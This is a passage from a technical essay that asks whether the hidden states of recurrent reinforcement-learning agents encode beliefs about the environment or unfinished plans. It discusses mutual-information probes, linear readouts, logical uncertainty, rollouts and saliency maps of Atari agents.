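can't exceed the true mutual information, and training the scoring network pushes it up towards that limit. Mountain Hike has infinitely many possible positions, so there the experimenters approximated the belief by a cloud of sampled positions.

Return and mutual information both rose during training. The correlations below pool five types of recurrent network at many points in training.

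| Task | Linear correlation of return with mutual information | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, so these figures alone are weak evidence. Network types that struggled to earn reward, such as the LSTM in the T-Maze, also had less information about the belief, which is stronger evidence. The best networks in the shorter T-Maze reached about 6.5 bits out of a maximum of 6.67 (log₂ 102, because an optimal agent visits 102 states equally often).

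In the ordinary T-Maze the belief is always certain, so the near-perfect mutual information score measures only how well the hidden state identifies the true state. It doesn't show that the network represents degrees of confidence. The stochastic maze and Mountain Hike are better tests of that, because the agent has to remain unsure in them.

The T-Maze results also show how much the training objective matters. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return, though choosing the correct turn takes only one bit. The extra bits probably come from learning Q. With a treasure reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the value is about 3.3 at 10 steps from the treasure and about 1.8 at 40 steps, so a network that predicts values has to keep track of its position. As Lambrechts notes, predicting Q generally requires more information about the history than acting well does.

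In another experiment, Lambrechts added variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant belief and lost information about the irrelevant one. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. In 2025 slides, Lambrechts states that the network does not encode the belief about irrelevant variables, which is too strong. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the hidden state still had more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

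The 2022 work also tested histories that the trained policy would not normally produce. When the agent acted partly or entirely at random, mutual information still rose over training, but it was lower when the actions were more random. The networks had evidently learned something more general than a response to their usual histories.

### Networks that only predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied a simpler case, a network that only predicts future reward and takes no actions. In their tasks, taken from experiments on mice, an odour signals that a reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one version the reward never comes on 10% of trials. The longer the wait in that version, the more likely it is that no reward is coming. They divided time into 200-millisecond steps, which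 gave 25 possible states, and trained 12 networks of 50 units on each version.

They then fitted a linear readout from the network's activations to the 25 probabilities in the belief. In the two versions, it explained 61% and 67% of the variance in held-out beliefs, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. The networks had learned to output a single number, the expected reward, so the improvement isn't a trivial result of the training objective.

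Belief-like activations weren't necessary for that prediction, however. Networks with only two units predicted value accurately, but a linear readout recovered much less of the belief from them. The reason lies in how value depends on belief when there are no actions to choose:

V = Σ_s V(s) · b(s)

A network can compute this weighted sum correctly without keeping all 25 probabilities separate. Larger networks had more belief-like activations but did not make better predictions.

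Hennig and colleagues also trained only the output of some networks, leaving their recurrent weights at suitable random values. These networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear readout could recover beliefs from them too. But their activations changed differently over time. After an odour, the correct belief can take up to 14 steps to settle, because a reward may still come. It settles sooner after a reward, because the next odour is at least 10 steps away. Every fully trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, whereas the best random networks took around 200 steps in both cases.

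The match was not perfect. In another task, the size of the reward depended on which of two hidden blocks a trial belonged to, and the belief about the block should have persisted until new evidence came. The trained networks approximated this well over the range of waiting times used in training, with distinct activations for the two blocks. But if nothing happened for long enough, the activations converged.

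### Recovering and constructing beliefs

*Echo of Bayes*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, hypothesizes that the memory an agent learns carries out approximate Bayesian inference. Its experiments use two environments in which the experimenters know the true state but the agent doesn't. Probes on the hidden states of trained recurrent networks reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the correct ones. This is direct evidence that the hidden state contains enough information to recover a belief, but it doesn't show whether the network or the probe does the inference.

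Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead what a very simple network could compute. In a linear recurrent network, the new hidden state is a fixed or input-dependent matrix times the old one, plus a term for the latest input. The belief update is not linear, because it multiplies probabilities and rescales them. Taking logarithms removes much of the difficulty. If w holds one score for each state, and applying the softmax function to the scores gives the belief, the update becomes

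w_new = log(T · exp(w_old)) + log(probability of the observation in each state)

The remaining obstacle is the first term. If every state leads to one next state and no two states lead to the same one, T only reorders the scores. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, and a linear network can reproduce the scores exactly. In Tiger, the simplest example, each "left" report adds log 4 to the difference between the two scores and each "right" report subtracts it, so a network that counts "left" reports minus "right" reports tracks the belief exactly. A count of 2 corresponds to a belief of 94%, although no unit has the value 0.94.

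Most environments don't follow this pattern exactly, so Zhao and colleagues also analysed transitions that depart from it with a small probability, of order ε. Their Adaptive Logit Filter reorders the old scores, shrinks them slightly and adds a small multiple of the new evidence. The shrinking lets old evidence fade, so the filter can recover after an unexpected move. As ε approaches zero, the filter's error rate is of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as for exact Bayesian inference.

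The filters were tested in RingWorld, a game with 12 positions around a ring. The agent may overshoot or slip, each with probability 0.05, and it observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. Agents that received the exact belief had the best returns, and agents that received the Adaptive Logit Filter's scores also learned quickly. S5, a learned linear memory, did worse even with 256 units.

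These results prove that a linear memory can hold a belief, or something close to it, in a space no larger than the number of states. They don't show that trained agents do so, because Zhao and colleagues built both filters from their knowledge of the environment. The results also point to a limit on the approach. If the environment is so random that the next state doesn't depend on the last one, the agent can compute its belief from the current observation alone and needs no memory to track it.

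### A complete record would contain the same information

A third invented agent, C, plays Tiger by keeping a list of reports. Its hidden state has a slot for each report, and its network writes "left" or "right" in the next free slot without doing any arithmetic. After two reports, the hidden state contains "left, left" but no odds or count.

C's hidden state nevertheless has the maximum possible mutual information with the belief. Mutual information is I(h; b) = H(b) − H(b | h), where H(b) is the uncertainty about the belief and H(b | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. The belief is a function of the history, so if the history can be recovered from h, the belief can be too, which makes H(b | h) = 0 and I(h; b) = H(b). The same holds for any hidden state that encodes the whole history without loss, however scrambled the code. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues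 (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, suspect that large untrained networks come close to this.

If C plays well, the layers that choose its action must work out the odds from the list at every step. C then uses a belief but doesn't carry it forward. High mutual information cannot distinguish C from an agent that keeps a running probability.

RingWorld shows that an agent can have all the information it needs in a form that is hard to use. Some agents received the exact scores w without the softmax. These scores determine the belief completely, but the agents learned slowly and with very uneven results because the scores grew more negative during the game. Agents that received the scores after the softmax had no extra information, yet they earned the best returns in the experiment.

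Lambrechts's results on irrelevant variables are a good reply to part of this objection. A complete record would include the observations of the drifting variables, so its information about them would stay at the maximum. In the trained networks, that information fell. The variables drifted regardless of what the agent did, so the fall probably reflects a change in the network rather than in where the agent went. Training had made the hidden state selective, unlike C's list. But an agent that recorded only the relevant reports would show the same pattern and still compute no probabilities.

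Another reply is that a linear readout leaves most of the inference to the network, as it did with the Sokoban plans. This reply fails in Tiger with a stationary tiger, because a linear readout could add up the entries in C's list, and that sum gives the exact log odds. When the tiger moves, the correct update is no longer a plain sum, so success with a linear readout is stronger evidence that the network does the inference. Even then, a good linear fit needs a baseline, as the random networks that Hennig and colleagues tested show. The increase from about 40% to more than 60% of the variance is better evidence than the 60% alone.

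Similar reasoning may apply to Lambrechts's measurements. The scoring network has a limited size, so it probably underestimates information that is hard to extract. Part of the rise in estimated mutual information could come from the belief becoming easier to extract, which would be some evidence of inference in the recurrent network.

### Mapping in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison. They trained one network to map an agent's hidden states to the statistics that an optimal Bayesian agent would keep, and another to map those statistics back to hidden states. C passes the first test because its list determines the belief. It fails the second because "left" and "left, right, left" are different lists that give the same belief, and no function of the belief can return both. They also intervened on the agent by replacing a hidden state with its mapped counterpart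 and checking whether the output stayed the same.

They applied this to ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards. Trained networks behaved almost exactly like optimal Bayesian agents. Their hidden states mapped well to the ideal statistics, but the reverse mapping was less accurate in some tasks, probably because the networks preserve distinctions that a belief would drop. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same belief, but a trained network may end in different states. Reward does not push the network to merge these states if it acts correctly in both.

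Kuo and colleagues extended the comparison to six kinds of task, including Tiger and bandits whose rewards change over time. Agents trained only on reward came close to the optimal return in most tasks, but their hidden states could not be predicted well from the belief. The researchers also trained agents whose recurrent network learned to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate network chose the actions. These agents had a small layer that matched the belief much more closely, both when the layer was predicted from the belief and when the belief was predicted from the layer.

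However, that layer is not part of the hidden state. It receives the output of a recurrent network with 256 units, whose activations the agent carries forward, and those activations did not match the belief in either kind of agent. So even in the most favourable case, the agent carries a more detailed summary of the past and extracts something like a belief from it at each step.

These agents may still have beliefs. An agent that tracks the probability of the tiger's side perfectly would fail the reverse test if its hidden state also kept its last action or the number of steps so far. That failure shows that the hidden state contains more than a belief. Failing the forward test would show that part of the belief is missing.

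### What an agent needs may be coarser than the belief

An agent may also get just as much reward without tracking the whole belief. In the 2025 slides, Lambrechts calls a summary of the history sufficient for optimal control if the best policy based on that summary gets as much reward as the best policy based on the whole history. The belief meets this condition, but much smaller summaries can too.

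Suppose the tiger in the Tiger problem can be striped or white, and its growl hints at which. There are now four states, two sides times two colours, and the full belief has a probability for each. But the colour affects neither the rewards nor the accuracy of the reports about the side, so the agent can add the probabilities of the two colours for each side and keep only the probability that the tiger is on the left. Someone who tried to decode the full belief from the agent's hidden state would find the colour missing and might conclude that the agent reasoned badly, when it had only left out information it didn't need.

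The two-unit networks of Hennig and colleagues predicted value well but represented the belief poorly. So an agent's success in a partially observed task shows that it has some adequate summary of the past, but the experimenter still has to find out which one. A hidden state that doesn't match the full belief may still match the part that affects reward.

Hennig and colleagues suggest that a full belief would be more useful to an animal with changing goals, because it is sufficient for any task in the same environment. An agent trained on a single reward has no incentive to learn a full belief, but training it to predict observations might provide one, since prediction requires facts that earning the current reward doesn't. Kuo and colleagues report some evidence for this. They trained agents on the version of Tiger in which the tiger moves and listening is right 70% of the time, then tested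 them at 80% without further training. The agents that had learned to predict scored −15.9 on average, and the reward-only agents scored −25.6. However, the reward-only agents had already done worse at 70%, so some of the gap may have carried over.

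## Why an unfinished plan is not a belief about the world

The agents in Tiger and Mountain Hike had to act without seeing something that mattered, so it made sense to look for a belief in their hidden states. In a fully observed task, nothing relevant is hidden from the agent, but an unfinished plan can still look like a belief because it becomes more definite over time and predicts what will happen.

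### The argument from full observation

In a fully observed task, the frame x_t fixes the environment's state. Call that state s(x_t). The history on which a belief is based includes the latest frame, which leaves only one state possible, so

b_t(s) = 1 if s = s(x_t), and 0 otherwise

This belief depends on the latest frame and on nothing earlier. Anyone who has the frame can write the belief down, and the hidden state can't improve on it. In terms of mutual information,

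I(h; s | x) = H(s | x) − H(s | x, h) = 0 − 0 = 0

The frame fully determines the environment's state, so the hidden state h cannot add information about that state.

Agent A, which stood at a fork in a maze and marked squares outward from the goal, saw the same frame three times at the start. The correct belief was the same each time, since it gives probability 1 to the maze in the frame. But the marking in the hidden state spread further with each frame. No function can turn one belief into three different hidden states, so the hidden state is not just a re-encoding of the belief.

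That alone would be a weak result, because Mikulik and colleagues' tests of networks suggest that a hidden state can track a belief and also keep details that don't affect the agent's behavior. In A's case, though, the details beyond the belief decide the action. A waits twice and then goes left while the belief stays constant. Only the marking differs between the steps on which A waits and the step on which it moves.

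The argument allows for a copy of the maze in A's hidden state. A probe might decode the position of every wall, but the frame shows the same walls. The hidden state can also add information about the future, but only about what the agent is going to do. An onlooker usually doesn't know the agent's coming actions, and A's marks help to predict them. An onlooker who already knew the current state and all those actions would gain nothing from the hidden state.

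### What a repeated frame does to a belief

The same reasoning gives a test for agents whose workings nobody understands yet. Suppose that nothing in the environment changes between two time steps and that the sensor is exact, meaning that a given state always produces the same frame. The sum in the belief update then leaves b as it was, and the update reduces to

b′(s) = η · O(o | s) · b(s)

After the agent has seen frame o once, every state that could not have produced o has probability 0. For every remaining state, O(o | s) = 1. Seeing o again multiplies their probabilities by 1, so η = 1 and b′ = b, however many times o repeats.

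This derivation doesn't require full observation. If two rooms look exactly alike, an agent with even odds between them still has even odds after facing the same wall for an hour. So if repetition improves an agent's decisions under these conditions, the improvement doesn't come from updating a belief about the environment. The DRC's gain from thinking steps in Sokoban is such an improvement. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 is unlikely to have used the extra time only to recognise the picture, because each square of its board was a single pixel and each type of tile had its own colour.

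The hidden state has to improve, since activations can drift on a repeated frame without doing anything useful. The environment must also stay the same, including the parts the agent can't see. The networks that Hennig and colleagues trained wait for a reward that may never come. They get the same empty observation at every step of the wait, yet the correct belief shifts towards "no reward". In a partially observed task, an experimenter therefore has to know how the unseen parts of the environment behave before applying the test.

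### Noisy sensors

A sensor that makes errors is a harder case. In Tiger, a second report of "left" raised the belief from 80% to 94%, although the tiger had not moved. Each report had its own chance of being wrong, so two that agree are better evidence than one. An agent that improves while it keeps hearing "left" may therefore only be updating a belief.

How much a second report adds depends on the sensor. If reports are correct with probability q, each "left" multiplies the odds by q / (1 − q). From even odds, this gives:

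| Reports are correct | Belief after one "left" | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

Repeated sensor readings stop helping as the sensor becomes exact, but extra computation may still help. An experimenter could therefore train agents at several noise levels and measure how much improvement remains at the lowest.

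Another option is to record a single noisy report and replay it, error included. Someone who knew about the replay would learn nothing after the first copy, and their best guess about the tiger would still be right 80% of the time. The agent doesn't know about the replay, so if it learned to expect independent errors, its belief will climb to 94% and beyond without its guesses becoming more accurate. If its guesses do become more accurate during a replay, the network must be making better use of the report it already had.

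### The step limit as a hidden clock

The full-observation argument depends on the frame showing everything relevant, and a Sokoban frame shows not quite everything, because it omits the episode's step limit and the number of steps so far. Guez and colleagues describe most of their environments as fully observable, but they ended each Sokoban episode after 120 frames. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same limit when they evaluated their network on ordinary boards, but in training they drew a limit at random between 91 and 120 steps for each episode.

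*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when a task has a time limit, the remaining time is part of the environment's state. An agent that can't see it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the paper's smallest example, the agent can stay in a safe place for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1, followed by a reward of -1 for each later step in the trap. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, for a total reward of 1. An agent that can't see the remaining time does best by never jumping, for a total of 0. The effect also appears in standard benchmarks. An agent controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, when given the remaining time, learned to throw itself forward just before the end.

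Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never varies, an agent can measure the elapsed time itself. A recurrent agent could keep the count in its hidden state, which would then hold a fact about the environment that no single frame shows. With random limits, even a perfect count leaves some uncertainty about when the episode will end. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training episodes, the next step had a 1 in 30 chance of being the last after 90 steps, and a 1 in 10 chance if the episode was still running after 110.

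Strictly speaking, the correct belief in Sokoban does change on a repeated frame, because an agent that counts steps will count thinking steps too. But this can hardly explain why thinking steps help, since knowing that six fewer steps remain doesn't help the agent choose which box to push first. The step limit is also far away when the agent makes most of its early decisions. Taufeeque and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward 91 steps away counts for 0.97^91, or about 6% of its full value.

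An experimenter can remove the doubt by following Pardo and colleagues and adding the remaining time to the agent's input, which makes the observation complete. A reset also helps distinguish a clock from a plan, because repeated frames can restore A's marks afterward but not a lost count.

A count of steps can be information about the environment or internal bookkeeping, depending on what the agent uses it for. One agent may use the count to predict when an episode will end. The agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses it to adjust its learning rule, which becomes more optimistic and more far-sighted as time passes. The paper classes this count as algorithmic state, the category that *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* uses for data kept for later computation.

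### A plan as a belief about the agent's own actions

Someone could accept all of this and still call the plan a belief about what the agent itself will do. This view has some merit, since A's marks reduce an onlooker's uncertainty about A's next moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also define a represented plan partly by prediction. They require that a simple model can recover the agent's future actions from its hidden state, given the situations in which the agent will act.

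Their definition also requires that changing the hidden state change the actions to match, which sets plans apart from beliefs about independent facts. Suppose the lamp was red and an experimenter edits agent B's hidden state to record green. The lamp was still red, and B takes the wrong turn. If the experimenter redraws A's marks to lead right, A goes right, and the supposed belief that A would go right comes true because of the edit. In the DRC, edits to a box's planned direction changed its movement to match in 49% of cases. The figure was 83% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted success with any of them.

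Calling the plan a belief also means judging it by how accurately it predicts the agent's actions. But a hidden state that correctly predicts that the agent will push a box into a corner would be a terrible plan. Thinking steps increase the share of levels the agent solves, and more accurate predictions of its own actions would not by themselves explain that increase.

The standard belief update can't produce such a belief either, because it takes the action as given and returns probabilities for the environment's states. To get probabilities for actions, one would have to treat the agent's network as part of the environment, and the hidden state would then be information about a system that includes it. This would be true of every hidden state, so the belief reading could never be wrong and would no longer distinguish A from B.

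### Uncertainty about the answer to a calculation

A better defence of the belief reading is that A knows where the walls are but not yet which branch leads to the goal. It has all the information it needs but hasn't worked out the answer, which is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, our uncertainty is empirical, and thinking won't settle it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can work out the answer without any new observation.

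Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to work by Good in 1950.

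The same thing happens in A's maze. Let Y be the claim that the left branch leads to the goal. The probability of Y is the sum of b(s) over the states in which Y is true. The first frame leaves only one possible state, and Y is true in it, so Y already has probability 1. The belief update assumes an agent that has drawn every consequence of what it knows, but A waits because it has not done so.

We could still say that A is logically uncertain on the first frame and certain by the third. That description fits some outputs of real networks fairly well. The DRC, for example, estimates its future reward. Moves in Sokoban are deterministic, so if the agent always takes the action it rates highest, the frame and the hidden state already determine whether it will solve the level. An estimate halfway between success and failure is then a kind of expectation about a calculation the network hasn't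 finished.

But experimenters who adopt this reading no longer have a standard to compare the hidden state with. In Tiger, they can calculate the correct belief after every report. No comparable formula gives the right degree of confidence in a route after three ticks, because that depends on which steps of the calculation the network has done. Some proposals, such as Hacking's in 1967, apply the law about implication only after someone has proved the implication, but this leaves open which probabilities to assign before then.

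Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution. They treat the probability of a claim as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. Their algorithm meets this condition. If late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, and it uses resources inefficiently, so an experimenter can't use it to determine how confident a small network should be after nine ticks.

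Some looser requirements would be easier to check. About 70% of the routes to which a network gives a 70% chance should work, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes should not add up to more than 1. A's marks can't be checked this way, because a square is either marked or unmarked. The DRC's activations vary in strength, but its rival routes compete in something like a race, so a route's strength is a doubtful measure of its chance of being right.

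The redefinition also means that calling A's marks a belief no longer implies that A is missing a fact. A better sensor or a longer memory should help an agent that is unsure about the world, but an agent that is unsure about a calculation needs more ticks or a more efficient method.

### Agents that need both

Many tasks both hide information and require planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent in which the two are unusually easy to separate. The agent, a recurrent network with 100 units, moves through a 4 × 4 maze whose edges wrap around. It receives its location, the walls and the elapsed time as inputs, so only the location of the reward is hidden. Each time the agent finds the reward, the environment moves the agent to a random square, and it can return to the reward until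 20 seconds are up.

The agent needs a belief about where the reward is. Every empty square it visits rules out one possibility. Once it has ruled out 10 of the 16 squares, each of the other six has probability 1/6, and when it finds the reward, that square has probability 1. It then has enough information to work out the shortest way back.

The agent can still benefit from planning. Instead of making a move, which takes 400 milliseconds of simulated time, it can spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. It draws the moves from its own policy and uses a learned model to predict where they lead. The network then receives the sequence as extra input, along with a signal for whether the sequence reached the imagined goal. Because the agent generates all this itself, a rollout adds no information about the maze.

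Jensen and colleagues made the agent perform a fixed number of rollouts just after it first found the reward, and then prevented any more. The more rollouts it performed, the fewer steps it took to return to the reward, up to at least 15 rollouts. When the researchers ran the same number of updates but blanked out the feedback from the rollouts, the improvement was much smaller. Unlike the DRC, which gains from extra ticks alone, this network mostly needed the results of its rollouts. The agent's choice of moves also became less random as rollouts accumulated, but because it had already found the reward, this does not show growing certainty about the world.

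In another experiment, the researchers started from the same maze, location and hidden state each time and sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The agent was more likely to take the first move it had imagined after the successful rollout, and less likely after the unsuccessful one. The evidence about the environment was identical in both cases, so the correct belief was too. The difference in the agent's policy must therefore have come from the computation.

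Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size performed more early in training. This fits the idea that planning makes up for what a network can't do, or hasn't yet learned to do, in a single update. The agent also uses its belief to plan. While exploring, it plans towards the location it considers most likely, and it plans more in the later stages, when fewer possibilities remain.

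Belief and planning are much harder to separate in ForageWorld, the game that *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* introduced. The agent sees 9 × 11 squares of a 96 × 96 arena, where it has to find food and water and avoid predators. Food patches run out and slowly refill, so the agent has to remember several of them. Agents without recurrence did much worse. The recurrent agents favoured patches they had visited recently or where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators. An ideal belief would cover all these facts and the agent's own position.

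The evidence for planning is that a linear decoder could read the agent's future position from its hidden state. An April 2026 article about *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* calls this "a strong indicator of planning". But the decoder might need only information about the agent's current position. The agents periodically return to the centre of the arena, so an agent far to the east will probably be further west later, whether or not it has planned the trip. This tendency could help the decoder beat the baseline it was tested against, which was derived from how far agents move on average.

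Two other results don't settle the question. The decoder did better than chance only on agents that had also been trained to report their own position, which we would expect if its predictions came mainly from the current position. The units that encoded past positions only partly overlapped with those that encoded future positions, and the overlap shrank at longer time spans. This may reflect a separation between memory and planning, but a decoder might rely on different units even if the network had no plan, because past and future positions are different targets.

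According to the article, behavior alone can hardly distinguish an agent that plans its route to food from one that decides step by step or follows a simple rule. An experiment like Jensen and colleagues' would be more informative. An experimenter could freeze the whole game, including hunger and the animals out of sight, and show the agent the same frame for several steps. The agent could not tell that the game was frozen, so its belief about distant animals should become vaguer, as it would if they were still moving. If it still chose better patches or took shorter routes afterwards, the improvement would probably come from the extra computation.

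The opposite experiment would keep the number of ticks the same and change the evidence, for example by putting a rich patch to the north instead of the south in an earlier frame. Both the agent's memory of the patch and any plan based on it should then change. A route to a remembered patch ends at that patch, so a probe for the patch's location might succeed by reading only the route. This can't happen in Sokoban, where the board has no hidden facts for a plan to reveal.

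Editing the route could help separate the two. If the agent makes a detour and still reaches the same patch, it probably stores the patch's location separately from the route. If it wanders away and never returns, the route may have been its only record of where the patch was, although the edit could also have disrupted the network in some other way.

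## Why the salient part of the current frame may not explain the action

An unfinished plan can also mislead people who never look inside the hidden state. To explain an agent's action, researchers often look for the part of the current frame that most affected its choice. That part may explain little if earlier frames had already determined the choice, even when the current frame still shows the whole scene.

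### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency maps score each pixel x_i of a frame by the size of ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which an output f changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. These gradient maps take little compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found those of game-playing agents hard to interpret. They suggest that the gradient often points towards changes that would turn the frame into one the game could never show.

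Their alternative was to blur a small patch of the frame and measure how much the network's output changed. Blurring the ball in a frame of Pong, for example, leaves the network less certain where the ball is. With a patch blurred around pixel (i, j), the frame becomes

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t · (1 − M) + blur(I_t) · M

Here I_t is the frame at time step t, blur(I_t) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out around it. The saliency of the patch is

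S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I_1, …, I_(t−1), I_t) − π(I_1, …, I_(t−1), Φ(I_t, i, j))‖²

where π gives the logits, the raw scores for each action that the network then turns into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 scores for a frame of 80 × 80 pixels.

Only frame t differs between the two terms. In a recurrent agent, the earlier frames affect the action only through the hidden state h_(t−1), so we can also write the score as

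S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖g(h_(t−1), I_t) − g(h_(t−1), Φ(I_t, i, j))‖²

where g stands for everything the network does during step t. Both terms contain the same h_(t−1). The score therefore measures what a patch of this frame adds, given the hidden state that has already formed. People who ask why an agent went left usually want to know something broader, such as whether it would have gone elsewhere if the goal had been elsewhere all along. In causal inference, the narrower quantity is a direct effect and the broader one a total effect. A gradient taken with respect to frame t also holds the hidden state fixed, although Wang and colleagues extend theirs to earlier frames.

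### What agent A's map would miss

Agent A, at its fork in the maze, waits on the first two frames and goes left on the third. To find what a saliency map of frame 3 would mark, we can erase the goal or paint a wall over an open square, which are simpler edits than a blur. Suppose A's network gives a logit of 4 to the action it takes and 0 to the others. An edit that makes A wait instead of going left then changes two logits by 4 each, for a score of ½(4² + 4²) = 16.

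| Edit | Marking extends to, after step 3 | Action at step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | left | – |
| Erase the goal in frame 3 | 9 | left | 0 |
| Wall on the square to A's left in frame 3 | 6 | wait | 16 |
| Erase the goal in frame 1 only | 6 | wait | 16 |

Erasing the goal in frame 3 changes nothing, because the marking spreads from squares that are already marked. It had reached distance 6 by the end of step 2, so it still reaches A on the eighth tick. A wall on the square to A's left stops it, because that square, at distance 7, is the next to be marked. Erasing the goal in frame 1 alone delays the marking by three ticks, because the network has no goal to mark outward from until frame 2. At the end of step 3, the marking is still two squares short of A.

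The map covers only edits to frame 3, so it would omit the last row. It would highlight the square to A's left and A's own square, since the network needs A's position to select which mark to read, but it would leave the goal blank. The goal's position determined the direction, though a reader of the map might conclude that A went left because the way was open. The way to the right was open as well. A would have gone right if the goal had been 8 squares to the right in all three frames, but if the goal had moved there only in frame 3, A would still have gone left, following marks from the goal's old position.

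Agent B's map is harder to misread. B turns left or right according to the colour of a lamp that frame 3 doesn't show, so nobody would expect frame 3 to explain the turn. In A's case the frame does show the goal, but the goal's score is zero. That score is correct, because erasing the goal at that moment has no effect, but readers can't infer from it that the goal had no effect earlier or that A isn't heading for it.

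### The Pong agent that seemed to ignore the ball

Something like this may have happened with a real agent, which Greydanus and colleagues trained to play Pong. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. The agent saw one frame at a time. Four convolutional layers processed the frame and passed the result to an LSTM with 256 units, which fed the outputs. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return.

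From watching the games, the researchers first thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But the saliency maps showed that as the ball approached, very little besides the agent's own paddle was salient, "not even the ball". They reasoned that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent has little need to check them in each frame. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of actions that reliably wins the point and had overfitted to this opponent.

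But the map would look much the same if the agent had been tracking the ball all along. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so a few frames are enough to predict where it will arrive, and the LSTM could carry that prediction forward. Suppose a tracker corrects its estimate of the ball's position by a tenth of the difference between the predicted and observed positions. If a blur shifts the ball's apparent position by 2 pixels, the estimate moves by only 0.2 pixels. Such small corrections can be enough when the ball's motion is predictable. The ball would then have low saliency in every frame, even though the tracker's estimate came entirely from observing it.

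So low saliency on the ball is compatible with both explanations. The saliency on the agent's paddle is slight evidence against a purely memorised sequence, because an agent replaying one wouldn't need to check where its paddle was. It might, however, use the paddle to keep its place in the sequence. The maps made after a kill shot, in which only the ball is salient, are also weak evidence for either explanation. By then the agent can't affect the point, so training has done little to shape its policy in those frames.

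An experimenter could test whether the agent tracks the ball or has memorised its actions by changing the ball's course in mid-flight and keeping the new course for several frames. An agent that tracked the ball would follow it, while one that had memorised its actions would move its paddle to the usual place. The published map was made without such a change, so it doesn't show which kind of agent this is.

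Later analyses of similar agents make the memorised sequence more plausible but do not confirm it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, 2018) trained a recurrent Pong agent that scored the maximum of 21, then converted its network into a finite-state machine. They reduced the hidden state and the features of the frame to a small number of discrete values, recorded which state followed which during play, and merged equivalent states. The smallest machine had 3 states and 10 kinds of observation. A given observation always led to the same next state, and so to the same action, whatever the previous state was. They concluded that the policy needed no memory.

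Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, analysed an agent of the same kind without merging its states and reached nearly the opposite view. Their larger machine had 384 states, but after simplification the frame affected what happened next at only one point in each round. An attention map for that point highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate series of actions for each. When they removed every branch but one, the agent followed a fixed series of actions that ignored the frames, and it still scored 21.

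One analysis thus describes a player that only reacts to frames, and the other a player that can do without them. Both descriptions can fit the same behaviour because the game is deterministic. If each moment of the usual game has its own frame, the rules "in this frame, go up" and "at this step, go up" produce the same actions. They produce different actions only when the agent sees something that doesn't belong to the usual game. The fixed series proves that Pong can be won without looking at the frames, but it doesn't show how the original network would respond to a ball in an unexpected place. Danesh and colleagues write that saliency maps applied to recurrent policies give no insight into how the policy uses its memory.

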